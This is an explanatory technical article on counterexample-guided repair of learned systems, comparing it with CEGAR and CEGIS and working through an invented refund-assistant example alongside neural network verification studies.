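# Counterexample-guided repair of learned systems

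## What a counterexample-guided repair loop is

A counterexample-guided repair loop is a procedure for correcting software whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from machine learning. Engineers find an input that makes the system break a stated rule, reduce it to the parts needed to trigger the failure, decide which component to suspect, and change that component. They then test the changed system on this failure and on saved earlier ones, and look for the next failure. The method comes from two older techniques for ordinary programs. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) verifies a fixed program using a simplified model, and counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) proposes new programs until one satisfies every case collected so far. Researchers have used such loops on neural networks since about 2010, and in 2026 several papers applied the same ideas to assistants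 and agents built from language models.

### The terms

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training or from code written by a model. It can be a single neural network or a pipeline of language models, prompts, document retrieval and ordinary code. Each concrete version of the system is called an implementation. Retraining the network, editing a prompt or rewriting a function produces the next implementation.

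The specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) expresses this mathematically as a property, which consists of the set *X* of inputs it applies to and the set *Y* of outputs it permits. A network *N* satisfies the property when *N*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*, and a counterexample is any *x* in *X* for which *N*(*x*) falls outside *Y*. Rules for a chatbot usually exist only in prose, but they still define both sets. For "Never promise a refund on a purchase more than 30 days old", the inputs are requests about older purchases, and the permitted outputs are replies that promise no refund. A counterexample for a chatbot has to include the retrieved documents, the date and the model's settings as well as the question.

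The meaning of "counterexample" varies a little. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, Castle and Rubeck (2026) describe a method in which a coding agent repairs programs and prompts. They reserve the term for a failure that exposes a missing or mistaken rule and that a human operator has approved. They call a failure under a rule already written down a regression. The definition from Boetius and colleagues covers both kinds of failure.

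The oracle is whatever decides whether an output meets the specification. It may be a proof tool, an automated test, a person, or a second model acting as judge. For a network with one numerical output, deciding only requires comparing numbers. Deciding is harder for an agent, a language model that works through several steps and calls tools. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that one query can have many acceptable answers, so a test that compares the reply with a single stored text will reject good replies.

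An oracle also detects only the errors it was built to check for. In Castle and Rubeck's demonstration, a program recommends a cat to an owner who has an allergy and wants a large, fluffy, affectionate animal. A Persian passes the check for whether the breed matches the owner's preferences, but it fails a separate check against the approved answer, which applies the allergy rule and names a Siberian. With the preference check alone, the Persian would have counted as a success despite violating the allergy rule.

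### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

Accuracy is an average over a sample of inputs, but a rule of the kind above covers every input in its set, including those no one thought to sample. A system can therefore have high accuracy and still break the rule.

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) measured the gap using a small network trained to predict the position of the end of an industrial robot arm along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 m of the centre, the range they considered safe for motion, and they required that the network never predict a position outside it. The network's estimated error on unseen examples was 0.024 m (root mean square), which they say practitioners would consider very satisfactory, and the largest error in that test was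 0.123 m.

A verification tool then searched for joint angles that would push the prediction out of range, and found some. The tightest range that could be guaranteed was ±0.575 m, about 64% wider than the intended one. For one input, the network predicted a position of 0.484 m when the true position was 0.17 m. That error is about thirteen times the average and more than twice the largest in the accuracy test. The accuracy figure was correct for the inputs tested, but none of them were like this one.

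### A running example

In an invented example, a telephone company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its retriever collects documents and records relevant to the request. A date reader, a short piece of code, converts written dates into calendar dates. A language model with a standing instruction writes the reply. The company allows the assistant to promise a refund only within 30 days of purchase.

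On 20 August a customer asks for her money back. The language model receives her request with eight items of context, and the assistant promises a refund she isn't entitled to. When the engineers rerun the request with the same eight items, the assistant makes the same wrong promise 90% of the time.

Two mistakes combine to cause the promise, though the engineers do not yet know this. Item 3 is a superseded policy page from when the company allowed 60 days. Item 6 gives the purchase date as 07/06, written day first, so 7 June, but the date reader takes the month first and reads it as 6 July. The purchase is actually 74 days old, too old even under the superseded policy. Counted from the misread date, it is 45 days old, which is past the current limit but within the old one. For this customer, neither mistake would produce the promise without the other, and the remaining six items do not contribute.

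### The steps in order

The loop starts when a search or a user finds a failure. For neural networks, a program can do the search. Boetius and colleagues distinguish verifiers, which are guaranteed to find a counterexample if one exists, from falsifiers, which search quickly but may miss one. They note that most verifiers support only fairly simple kinds of network. The telephone company has to rely on tests, logs and complaints instead. Either way, the result is an input, its circumstances and the incorrect output.

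Next the engineers confirm the failure. They check that the fault lies in the system, as Castle and Rubeck do by running each proposed case first and treating errors in the test data or the checker as separate work. They also check whether the failure recurs, which is difficult with agents. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives three reasons why a rerun seldom repeats the original run: language models do not return exactly the same result each time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness; tools read data that has since changed; and retries and routing alter how often a step runs. Chawla and Koul therefore record each model call, tool call and routing decision so that a developer can replay the run. This step produces an accepted counterexample and, where the system is random, a failure rate, which is 90% for the refund request.

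Eight context items are hard to reason about, so the engineers then reduce the case. The standard technique, delta debugging, removes parts of the input, runs the system again, and keeps any smaller version that still fails. The result is a minimal reproduction, a failing case from which no piece can be removed without the failure disappearing. For the telephone company, that should be items 3 and 6. *DDOR* (2026) applies delta debugging to prompts that language models wrongly refuse. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses a language model to translate old COBOL programs, delays reduction until the last round of repair for two reasons. Reducing early can steer the model towards too narrow a fix, and when the test registers only pass or fail, reduction can produce an input that fails for a different reason.

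Once the engineers have a small case, they can name a suspected module, the part of the system that they think needs changing on the evidence so far. Reading the log is often not enough to find it. Huo and colleagues write that in long agent runs, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Researchers therefore change something and run the system again. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes single steps of a failed run and re-executes what follows. *DAAF* (2026) replaces stored parts of the system and replays the request, because a failure may come from material that persists across requests, such as the superseded policy page. In the refund case, the engineers could reasonably suspect both the retriever and the date reader. Their choice of module remains a suspicion because a localised symptom can guide an effective fix without identifying a unique root cause, as *Repair or Resample?*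 (2026) found in a study of failures in systems of several cooperating agents. The engineers then pass the module, the minimal reproduction and the reason for suspicion on to the repair.

The repair changes that module, producing the next implementation. It may be a retraining run, an edit to a few weights, a new line in a prompt or a patch to code. Passing the concrete failing case to the repair step is useful. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model answered questions about what a machine must do, a solver checked each answer, and the model could then revise. In some runs the model received only the requirement that its answer had violated; in others it also received a specific situation in which the answer went wrong. First attempts were right 46.2% of the time in both conditions. After revision, accuracy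 was 18.5 points higher in the runs with the concrete counterexample.

A repair that fixes one case can still leave the system breaking the same rule in others. If the telephone company corrects only the date reader, it fixes this customer's wrong refund, but the old page stays in the index and could still lead the system to promise a refund on a 50-day-old purchase.

The engineers then retest the new implementation on every failure they have kept, since a repair can undo an earlier one. When a language model proposes the fixes, there is no guarantee that earlier failures will stay fixed, as *AutoCedar* (2026) points out for model-written access-control policies. Pulina and Tacchella found the same problem in networks. After they added a single training example and retrained, their tool sometimes could not confirm a range it had previously proved. The assistant's replies also vary randomly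 between runs. Before the repair, it already gave an acceptable reply in one rerun out of ten, so one acceptable reply afterwards is weak evidence that anything has changed. If the implementation fails the retest, the engineers send the failing case back for repair.

Finally, the engineers store the case and begin searching for the next failure. Castle and Rubeck keep an archive of every accepted counterexample, with its origin and the decision it led to, and a smaller regression set that each new implementation must pass. The regression set is useful even when nobody has made a repair. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running such a set automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the retrieval ranking changes, or the underlying documents undergo a major update.

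### Two lines of work

Research on network weights uses a short version of the loop. Pulina and Tacchella took inputs that broke the rule in a simplified model of their network, added them to the training data, and retrained. This narrowed the guaranteed range from ±0.575 m to ±0.45 m without human help. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that keeps a growing list of inputs the network gets wrong, looks for the smallest weight change that corrects all of them, and verifies the network again. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, the researchers stopped the procedure after several days, while the tool was still checking the third modified version. Boetius and colleagues describe the loop as alternating between finding a counterexample and removing it.

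Most of the other steps matter less in this setting because a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, a formula serves as the oracle, and the input is a fixed-length list of numbers. Goldberger and colleagues confine each change to a single layer to keep the computation manageable, not because they have evidence that the fault lies in that layer.

The 2026 work on agents and model-written programs has none of these conveniences. It has produced methods for nearly every step, but each method usually covers only one or two. Huo and colleagues divide the debugging of agents into capturing runs, diagnosing failures and turning the diagnosis into a fix, and they cite mostly different systems for each. Castle and Rubeck come closer to a complete loop, with triage, human approval, repair, retesting and an archive. However, their method does not shrink the failing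 input or locate the faulty module. The coding agent receives one failure at a time and may edit the written rules, the code and the prompts together.

No single paper appears to set out all seven steps. The full loop combines the search for violations from network verification, reduction from the debugging of ordinary programs, replay and fault-finding from research on agents, and the archive from Castle and Rubeck's repair method. The evidence for it is also piecemeal, coming from robot arms, collision-avoidance networks, COBOL translation and simulated refund agents. A result for one step on one of these systems may not carry over to the assistant at the telephone company.

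## Comparison with abstraction refinement in software model checking

Model checking automatically searches every state a program or circuit can reach for behaviour that breaks a rule. A state is one complete set of values for all the variables, so the number of possible states multiplies with each added variable. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) makes the search manageable by running it on a simplified model and adding detail only where a counterexample shows that the model is too crude.

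*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) sets out the procedure and applies it to hardware designs. It traces the use of counterexamples to refine a model back to Robert Kurshan's work in the 1990s, which either kept a variable whole or ignored it. The paper's own method can keep part of the information, such as only whether one variable is smaller than another.

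### Abstraction refinement step by step

The tool first sorts the program's states into groups and treats each group as a single state of the model. The model has a step from group A to group B whenever some state in A leads to some state in B. The model therefore includes every behavior of the program, and often behaviors the program doesn't have.

Clarke and colleagues consider rules about all possible paths. If no path through the model breaks such a rule, no path through the program does either, and the procedure ends with a proof. If a path through the model does break the rule, the program may still be correct, because the path may use a step that the grouping introduced. A violation that occurs in the model but not in the program is called a spurious counterexample. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose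 the model merges green and yellow into "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" leads to "go", and the model can stay there forever. This breaks the rule that the light must always turn red again, even though the real light always does.

To find out whether a counterexample is spurious, the tool follows it through the real program one step at a time. In another example from the same paper, a variable takes values from 1 to 12, the model groups them in threes, and the check returns a path through the four groups in order. The tool begins with the possible starting values in the first group, which are 1, 2 and 3. The program can then reach 4, 5 and 6 in the second group, but only 9 in the third. Since 9 has no step into the fourth group, the counterexample is spurious. The model allowed the path because 7, which is in the same group as 9, does have a step into the fourth group, even though the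 program never reaches 7.

The tool then refines the model by splitting the third group so that 7 and 9 fall on different sides. The remaining value, 8, is neither reachable nor connected to the fourth group, so it could go on either side. Clarke and colleagues prove that leftover states like this make it NP-hard to find the split with the fewest new groups, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They use a fast rule that puts the leftover states with 7, and accept a somewhat larger model than necessary.

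After the split, the tool builds the new model and checks it again. Each refinement divides a group of states, and a finite program has only finitely many states. So the procedure must end with a proof or a real counterexample, provided that every violation of the rule takes the form of a path or a loop.

The largest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor, described in about 10,000 lines of code even after Fujitsu's engineers had simplified it by hand. Two other model checkers failed to verify it. The new tool removed 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times, and found a previously unknown bug. On public benchmark designs, the tool cut the time to check a PCI bus from 2,343 seconds to 546, but it saved five seconds or less on three of the other four designs.

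### A toy program

The whole procedure fits on a program of two lines:

```
x := 5
if x < 0 then error
```

The rule is that the program must never reach the error. Here the model uses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the variables. It treats two states as the same if they are at the same line and agree on every predicate.

At first there are no predicates, so the model records only the current line, not the value of *x*. It can therefore take either branch at the second line, and one of them leads to the error. The tool checks whether the real program can follow this path. That would require *x* to be both equal to 5 and less than 0, which is impossible, so the counterexample is spurious.

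The tool now adds the predicate "*x* is at least 0" and checks again. After the first line the predicate is true. The error branch requires it to be false, so no path in the model reaches the error, and the program is safe. (Clarke and colleagues build their first model from the conditions that appear in the program. Their method would have distinguished negative from non-negative values at the outset and needed no refinement here.)

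If the first line is instead `x := -1`, the first check returns the same path to the error, but the real program can follow it, since −1 is less than 0. The tool reports a bug and stops. The procedure has no step that changes the program, so a programmer has to decide whether the assignment or the condition is wrong.

The main difference between CEGAR and a repair loop is that CEGAR stops when it finds a real counterexample, whereas a repair loop starts repairing the system. CEGAR continues only if the counterexample is spurious, in which case it refines the abstraction and checks again.

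### How SLAM and BLAST find predicates

In the toy program the right predicate was easy to guess, but a practical tool has to find it automatically. Microsoft researchers built an early example, SLAM, for C programs. In *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, Ball and Rajamani (2001) applied it to Windows NT device drivers to check, among other things, that they used locks correctly. *An overview of SLAM* (Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2009) describes its three components. The first translates the C program into one whose only variables record whether each predicate is true or false. The second searches the translated program for a violation. If there is one, the third tests whether the original program can follow the same path. If it can't, the third component looks for predicates that rule out that path.

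Bloem (2005), in *SLAM 2*, gives a small example. A program sets *x* to 4, adds 1 if *x* equals 4, and then asserts that *x* equals 5. The model starts with one predicate, "*x* equals 5". That predicate is false after the first line, but this doesn't determine whether *x* equals 4. The model can therefore enter the branch, add 1, and still end with a value other than 5.

Reasoning backwards from the failed assertion shows why the real program cannot do this. If *x* is not 5 at the end, it was not 4 before the addition. But the program adds 1 only when *x* is 4. This contradiction supplies the missing predicate, "*x* equals 4". With both predicates, the model must enter the branch and leave it with *x* equal to 5, so the assertion holds.

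BLAST, another checker for C programs, obtains predicates by Craig interpolation. It splits an impossible path in two and looks for a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and mentions only variables that appear in both. In the toy program, the first part establishes that *x* equals 5 and the second requires *x* to be negative, so "*x* is at least 0" meets all three conditions. Beyer, Löwe and colleagues (2013) explain in *Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification* that such tools also save effort through lazy abstraction. The tools add a new predicate only where the program needs it, and keep the parts of the model that the spurious path did not affect.

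The choice of predicate can determine whether the procedure finishes. Suppose a program sets *x* to 0, adds 1 any number of times, and then reports an error if *x* is negative. A tool could exclude the path with no additions using "*x* equals 0", the path with one addition using "*x* equals 1", and so on without end. The predicate "*x* is at least 0" excludes all of these paths at once. *Path Invariants* (2007) identifies removing one path at a time as the main limitation of CEGAR. In a lecture on SLAM in *Software Model Checking*, Ball sets the goal of finding predicates that rule out many impossible paths together.

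### Inductive synthesis step by step

CEGIS fills in the missing parts of an incomplete program, which *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) calls a sketch. The programmer writes the sketch's structure and leaves holes for details that are hard to get right, such as constants or the contents of a table. A separate specification, usually a slow but simple program, defines the correct output for every input.

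The tool must find values *c* for the holes that make the sketch *S* match the specification *P* on every input, so that *P*(*x*) = *S*(*x*, *c*) for all *x*. It divides this problem between two solvers. The synthesiser finds values that work for a short list of inputs, beginning with a single random one. The verifier then looks for an input on which the completed program goes wrong. If it finds one, the tool adds it to the list, and the synthesiser must find values that work for the whole list.

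Solar-Lezama (2009), in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, gives a sketch with one hole, an unknown number by which the program must multiply *x* to get *x* + *x*. If the first random input is 0, any number works, so the synthesiser might choose 7. The verifier then returns the input 1, for which the program gives 7 instead of 2. The number must now work for both inputs, which leaves only 2. The verifier finds no further counterexample, so the program is finished.

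If the required result is *x* times *x* instead, the constant must be 1 for input 1 and 2 for input 2. No single value satisfies both, so the synthesiser reports that the sketch cannot work. This shows the programmer that the structure of the sketch has to change and that searching further for a constant is futile.

A sketch with two holes, *a* and *b*, shows why old entries must stay on the list. Suppose the program computes *ax* + *b*, and the correct answer is 2*x* + 1. Given only the input 0, the synthesiser may choose *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The verifier returns the input 1, where the answer should be 3. If the synthesiser considered only this input, it could choose *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, which is wrong for 0, and the two candidates could alternate forever. With both inputs on the list, *b* must be 1 and *a* must be 2.

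Solar-Lezama and colleagues work with programs whose inputs have a fixed number of bits. The verifier never returns an input that is already on the list, so in the worst case the list grows to include every possible input, and then the synthesiser's answer must be right. In practice the list stays short. A program that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and the tool completed the sketch in 59 rounds. In their tests, the number of rounds grew roughly with the number of unknown bits in the holes and depended little on the number of possible inputs.

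The largest sketch had 8,192 unknown bits and took 511 rounds, so these figures give no reliable estimate for a neural network with millions of weights. The figures do suggest that a repair with few adjustable parts needs fewer counterexamples to determine it.

### Why repair is closer to synthesis

The repair problem for networks has the same form as the synthesis problem, with weights in place of the values in the holes. Boetius and colleagues define it as finding weights for which the network gives a permitted output on every input the specification covers. In each round, their procedure looks for weights that satisfy the specification on all counterexamples stored so far, then runs a verifier on the result. CEGAR instead keeps the program fixed and searches for a model detailed enough to settle whether that program is correct.

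In their study of agent-written repairs, Castle and Rubeck name CEGIS as their model. A coding agent replaces the synthesiser, and automated tests and a reviewer replace the verifier. The stored input is a failure that the operator has approved, with its corrected output. They say classical CEGIS gives stronger guarantees when the program, the specification and the check can all be expressed in a formal language, but that business rules written in prose usually can't be.

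Repairing a learned system resembles counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) only in part. A CEGIS synthesiser either fills the holes in a program so that it satisfies every stored input or establishes that no values can. Retraining a network or asking a language model for a patch guarantees neither. Engineers therefore have to test each stored case after the repair, whereas a CEGIS synthesiser has already satisfied them all by the time it proposes a program. A failed attempt at repair may mean that the repair was impossible or only that the method did not find it.

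Repair also starts from a system that people already use. CEGIS can accept any completion that meets the specification, since the specification defines all the behaviour that matters. A rule about refunds leaves most of an assistant's behaviour undefined. An assistant that refused every refund would never break the rule, but it would be useless. Boetius and colleagues deal with this by also aiming to keep the repaired network good at its original task, which they measure by the training error or the distance between the old and new weights.

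The programmer of a sketch marks the holes in advance, but the telephone company's engineers have to decide where to put them. If they allow changes only to the date reader, they cannot also prevent the wrong promise on a 50-day-old purchase. As with the sketch that had only one constant, no change to the permitted part satisfies every case, so the engineers have to allow changes elsewhere.

CEGAR is a better guide than CEGIS for choosing where to make a repair. When CEGAR tests a counterexample, it finds the first step at which the model and the program diverge, then refines the model there. Engineers do something similar when they replay a failed agent run to find the decision that caused the error. CEGIS does not search for the place to change, because the programmer has already chosen which places may change.

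The specification can change too. In CEGIS it stays fixed while the candidates change, but every counterexample that Castle and Rubeck accept leads to a reviewed change in the written rules. An earlier candidate may therefore have met the specification in force at the time. Each stored case needs a record of the rule that applied to it, because otherwise a later reader cannot tell a mistake in the system from a change of policy.

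| | CEGAR | CEGIS | Counterexample-guided repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The simplified model; the program stays fixed | The values in the holes; the specification stays fixed | Weights, prompts, retrieval or code, and sometimes the written rules |
| What a counterexample shows | A bug in the program, or a model that is too crude | An input on which the candidate program is wrong | An input on which the current implementation breaks the specification |
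| What accumulates | Predicates, or a finer grouping of states | Inputs that every later candidate must satisfy | An archive of failures and a regression set |
| Who judges | A model checker, then a test of the path on the real program | A verifier that compares the candidate with the specification | A verifier for some networks; tests, people or a model for other systems |
| When termination is guaranteed | When the program has finitely many states and violations are paths or loops | When the program has finitely many inputs | Only for a few simple kinds of model |

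The last row matters because engineers might otherwise expect a guarantee proved for CEGIS to hold for the repair loop too. Boetius and colleagues point out that the earlier proof applies only to finite sets of inputs, while they study networks whose inputs can take infinitely many values.

### False alarms and world models

A spurious counterexample resembles a false alarm from an oracle, and *Path Invariants* calls it a "false alarm". In both cases, a tool reports a violation that did not occur, so changing the system in response would be a mistake. The report is still useful because it reveals a weakness in the checking method.

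In CEGAR, however, the program never produces the falsely reported behaviour, so the tool can expose the error by trying to follow the reported path. When an oracle raises a false alarm, the system did produce the output, but the oracle misjudged it. Suppose the telephone company's assistant writes, "We can't refund this purchase, but the warranty may cover a repair", and a judging model counts this as a promise of a refund. Rerunning the assistant would produce the same acceptable reply and probably the same wrong verdict, so someone has to compare the reply with the rule.

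An oracle can also miss real violations. In CEGAR, the simplified model includes every behaviour of the real program, so any violation in the program also appears in the model. A judging model, however, can accept a forbidden promise phrased in an unusual way, so a clean result from it is weaker evidence than a clean result from CEGAR.

Testing with a stand-in can produce a closer equivalent to a spurious counterexample. Suppose the engineers test the assistant with a fake customer database in which some purchases have no date, and the assistant promises refunds on those purchases. If the live database guarantees a date for every purchase, this failure cannot occur in real use. The remedy, as in CEGAR, is to make the simplified setting match the real one more closely.

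Learned world models fit CEGAR better than most learned systems do. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, and a planner uses it to choose a course of action. For example, a delivery robot's world model might not distinguish locked doors from unlocked ones. The planner finds a route through a storeroom, but when the robot tries it, the door is locked. The building has not changed, so the engineers correct the model by adding that distinction. This closely follows the example with the values 7 and 9, in which two states in one group allowed different next steps.

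A policy, which maps each situation directly to an action, fits CEGIS better. If the robot's policy is to drive toward the nearest door and the robot hits a locked one, the policy itself is wrong. The engineers change it and test the new version on the locked door and every earlier failure.

The analogy is limited even for a world model. A CEGAR model may contain steps that the program cannot take, but it never omits a step that the program can take. A model learned from examples can make both mistakes. If the robot's model wrongly marks an open door as locked, the planner will never propose a route through it, so no failed attempt will expose the error. Comparing predictions with reality only along the planner's chosen routes will miss mistakes of this kind.

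### Predicates kept between revisions

CEGAR normally discards its predicates when a check ends. Programs change many times, though, and many of the predicates found for one revision still apply to the next. Beyer and colleagues tested how much time keeping the predicates saves. After checking one revision, their tool wrote them to a small text file, then started the next revision's check from that file.

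The experiments checked 1,119 revisions of 62 Linux device drivers against six rules for using the Linux kernel correctly, such as the rule that a driver must release every lock it acquires, for a total of 4,193 checks. They excluded revisions known to break a rule, because a check that stops at the first bug may discover only some of the predicates, which would make the timings hard to compare.

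Reusing predicates made the average check of a later revision 4.3 times as fast. The total analysis time fell from 83,000 seconds to 23,000, and the tool completed 30 checks that had previously run out of time or memory. The stored files took up about 250 kilobytes in total.

The savings continued even when the code changed substantially. Successive revisions differed by 688 lines on average. When the researchers kept only every fourth revision, the average difference rose to 1,579 lines and the speedup fell to 3.0. In one driver for a television receiver, a revision changed the code enough to require new predicates for all the rules tested. For one of those rules, the tool needed 22 refinements with the stored file and 264 without it.

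Reusing old predicates can also slow verification. In one driver, three loops used the same variable as a counter, and the tool applied predicates about that variable in all three, even where they did not help. For one rule, checks that the tool could complete with or without reuse took about 50% longer with it. But reuse let the tool complete 18 of the 25 checks for that rule instead of 12. Later work has pursued the same aim with other kinds of stored results. *Efficient Summary Reuse for Software Regression Verification* reports saving between 84% and 93% of the analysis time on 3,675 revisions of 488 Linux drivers.

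A stored set of predicates is CEGAR's counterpart to a stored set of counterexamples, since both let what was learned from checking one version be used in checking the next. Beyer and colleagues note that even if a user supplies the predicate file for the wrong program, the result is still valid and verification is just slower. A wrong entry in a regression set, however, can make the result itself wrong. If the telephone company kept a test from when it had a 60-day refund policy, an assistant that correctly refused a refund after 45 days would fail it.

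A model checker that loses a predicate can work it out again from the program, but a team that deletes a counterexample to a learned system may be unable to find that failure again until another customer encounters it.

One driver in the study shows why every revision needs a check, even when the tool reuses predicates from earlier checks. Revisions 3 to 7 broke a rule about releasing a lock, and revision 8 fixed the bug. Revisions 9 to 11 broke the same rule again, and revision 12 satisfied it. Revision 12 merged two lines of development, so the revisions before it probably came from a branch without the fix. The predicates from the check of revision 8 remained useful throughout. They reduced the check of revision 12 from 43 refinements and 5 seconds to no refinements and about 1 second.

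### Abstraction refinement applied to networks

Researchers have also applied CEGAR to neural networks for its original purpose of verification, leaving the network unchanged. The network takes the place of the program, and the tool builds a simpler network whose behaviour covers that of the original.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, abstract a network by merging neurons. They choose the weights of the merged neurons so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output always stays below a limit, so does the original's.

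An invented network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, shows how this works. One neuron computes *a* − *b* and the other *b* − *a*, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is their sum, which equals the difference between the inputs and so never exceeds 1. The rule is that the output must not exceed 1.5.

To merge the two neurons safely, the tool takes the larger of the two weights on each input and adds the weights on their outputs. The merged network computes 2(*a* + *b*), which is never less than the original output. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 it gives 4, which breaks the rule, but the original network gives 0, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool then splits the merged neuron, which in this case restores the original network, and that network obeys the rule. Ideally, the tool can finish checking a large network while most neurons are still merged.

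If the limit were 0.5, the inputs *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would break the rule in both networks, since the merged network gives 2 and the original gives 1. The tool would report a real violation and leave the weights unchanged, as in the toy program with `x := -1`.

Pulina and Tacchella had combined verification and repair ten years earlier in their work on the robot arm. Their tool replaced each neuron's smooth activation function with a coarser version that gives a range of possible values, and narrowed the ranges when a counterexample proved spurious. This is ordinary CEGAR, but they also added spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained the network. The original network had not broken the rule on these inputs, but they marked places where the tool could not yet rule out a violation. Retraining changed the network's behaviour and made it easier to verify.

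## Confirming a failure and reducing it to a minimal reproduction

Pulina and Tacchella's network improved when they retrained it on violations that were not real, but engineers usually can't rely on false violations to help. They therefore check whether a reported failure is real and how often it recurs before repairing anything. Then they reduce the failing case to the parts needed to reproduce it.

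### Where counterexamples come from

The search for counterexamples in a neural network can use a verifier or a falsifier. Boetius and colleagues define both as tools that evaluate the network on concrete inputs, so any counterexample they return violates the formula. The verifier is slower, but only it can show that no counterexample exists. Neither tool can detect that the formula misstates the intended rule.

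Finding failures in live use requires no formula, and the cases are known to occur in practice. But a user has already experienced the failure, and the team hears only about failures that someone notices and reports. For example, a customer who receives a refund she isn't entitled to has little reason to report it.

In the company deployment behind Castle and Rubeck's method, production failures arrived as rows of data with wrong outputs. Experts in the business corrected them on a review screen, giving the right output and the reason for it. The reason matters because a coding agent that sees only a corrected row may memorise it. Experts can also recognise violations of unwritten rules, which no automatic check can do. But their time is expensive, and they make mistakes.

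A judging model is cheap enough to run on every reply, but when failures are rare, even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of the assistant's replies break the refund rule, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the good replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 bad ones and 198 good ones. More than two thirds of its flags are therefore false alarms, even though it judges about 98% of all replies correctly.

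Using several judges does not remove the problem. A panel of models filtered OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts meant to look harmful but be harmless, yet *DDOR* reports that many of them were unsafe. Models that read agents' logs make a similar mistake. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such models reported failures that had never occurred.

| Source | Main cost | What it misses | What causes false reports |
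|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Long runtimes; needs a formula | Nothing that the formula covers | A formula that misstates the rule |
| Falsifier | Short runtimes; needs a formula | Violations that its search does not reach | A formula that misstates the rule |
| Live use | A user has already met the failure | Failures that nobody notices or reports | Mistaken complaints |
| Human reviewers | Expert time | Cases that they have no time to read | Errors of judgement |
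| Model judges | One or more model calls per output | Violations in unusual wording | Good outputs that the judge misreads |

### The first violation or the worst one

An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, while an optimal verifier continues until it has found the worst. Boetius and colleagues rank counterexamples by giving each output a score that is negative when the output breaks the rule. For the robot arm, which must stay within 0.35 m of the centre, the score could be 0.35 minus the predicted distance. A prediction of 0.36 m then scores −0.01, and the prediction of 0.484 m scores −0.134. The optimal verifier returns the input with the lowest score, which they call the most-violating counterexample.

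The worst counterexample seems better to use for repair, since correcting it may also correct milder ones. Theory also supports this choice, because Boetius and colleagues prove that repair may never finish with an early-exit verifier, which stops at the first counterexample it finds.

Their experiments, published in 2023, nevertheless favoured the early-exit verifier. They ran one verification tool in both modes and used the same repair method throughout. The early-exit verifier led to faster repair in most cases across 50 repairs of a network that reads handwritten digits and 34 repairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but finding the worst counterexample took more time than the fewer rounds saved. In 150 repairs of smaller networks, which detect particle collisions or look up database records, the total times rarely differed by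 more than 30 seconds, and the researchers counted differences that small as ties.

The next experiment tested a falsifier on the digit network. The falsifier starts from an input, works out which small change would lower the score fastest, makes that change, moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary, and repeats. The search can end at an input where no small change lowers the score further, even though a violation exists elsewhere. Repair began with the falsifier and switched to the early-exit verifier only when the falsifier found no more violations.

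The falsifier was about ten times as fast as the verifier, and some of its counterexamples were worse violations than the verifier's, which made repair much faster. When the verifier was then run to confirm that the network was correct, it often found further counterexamples, and the network needed several more rounds of repair.

### Deciding what is at fault

A failed check can result from a fault in the system, the test case, the checker or the specification. Only the first calls for repairing the system.

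Castle and Rubeck first run each proposed case, and if the output is already right, they record the case as covered. If the output looks wrong, a reviewer first decides whether the implementation broke a written rule or the rules have a gap. Keeping this decision separate from any change to the rules stops a coding agent from justifying a bad repair by rewriting the rule. In one run of their cat-recommendation demonstration with GPT-5.4-mini, 8 of 14 prepared candidates became counterexamples.

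The tool ORFuzz, which generates prompts to test whether a model refuses harmless requests, can produce faulty test cases. *DDOR*, which proposes a competing tool, reports that 48% of the generated prompts used the instruction "Please repeat the following sentence", often followed by an openly malicious sentence. A model that refuses such a prompt may be behaving correctly, in which case changing it to pass the test would make it worse.

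A checker can report a failure that isn't real or miss one that is. In the earlier warranty example, the judging model raised a false alarm when it mistook the reply for a promise of a refund. Castle and Rubeck describe a missed failure in a program that corrects recorded working hours. The program may add a new entry when it should have changed an existing one. The total is still right, so a checker that looks only at the total accepts the repair. Having the checker also compare the type of operation fixes this.

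A gap in a specification can be as small as a single value. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* examines rules for a dialysis machine. One rule sets a limit of 0.2 mL of air for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and another sets 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so both apply at exactly 200 mL/min. The researchers found such cases by having a language model translate each requirement into logic five times, then using a solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. The solver found differences in meaning for 12 of the 64 requirements.

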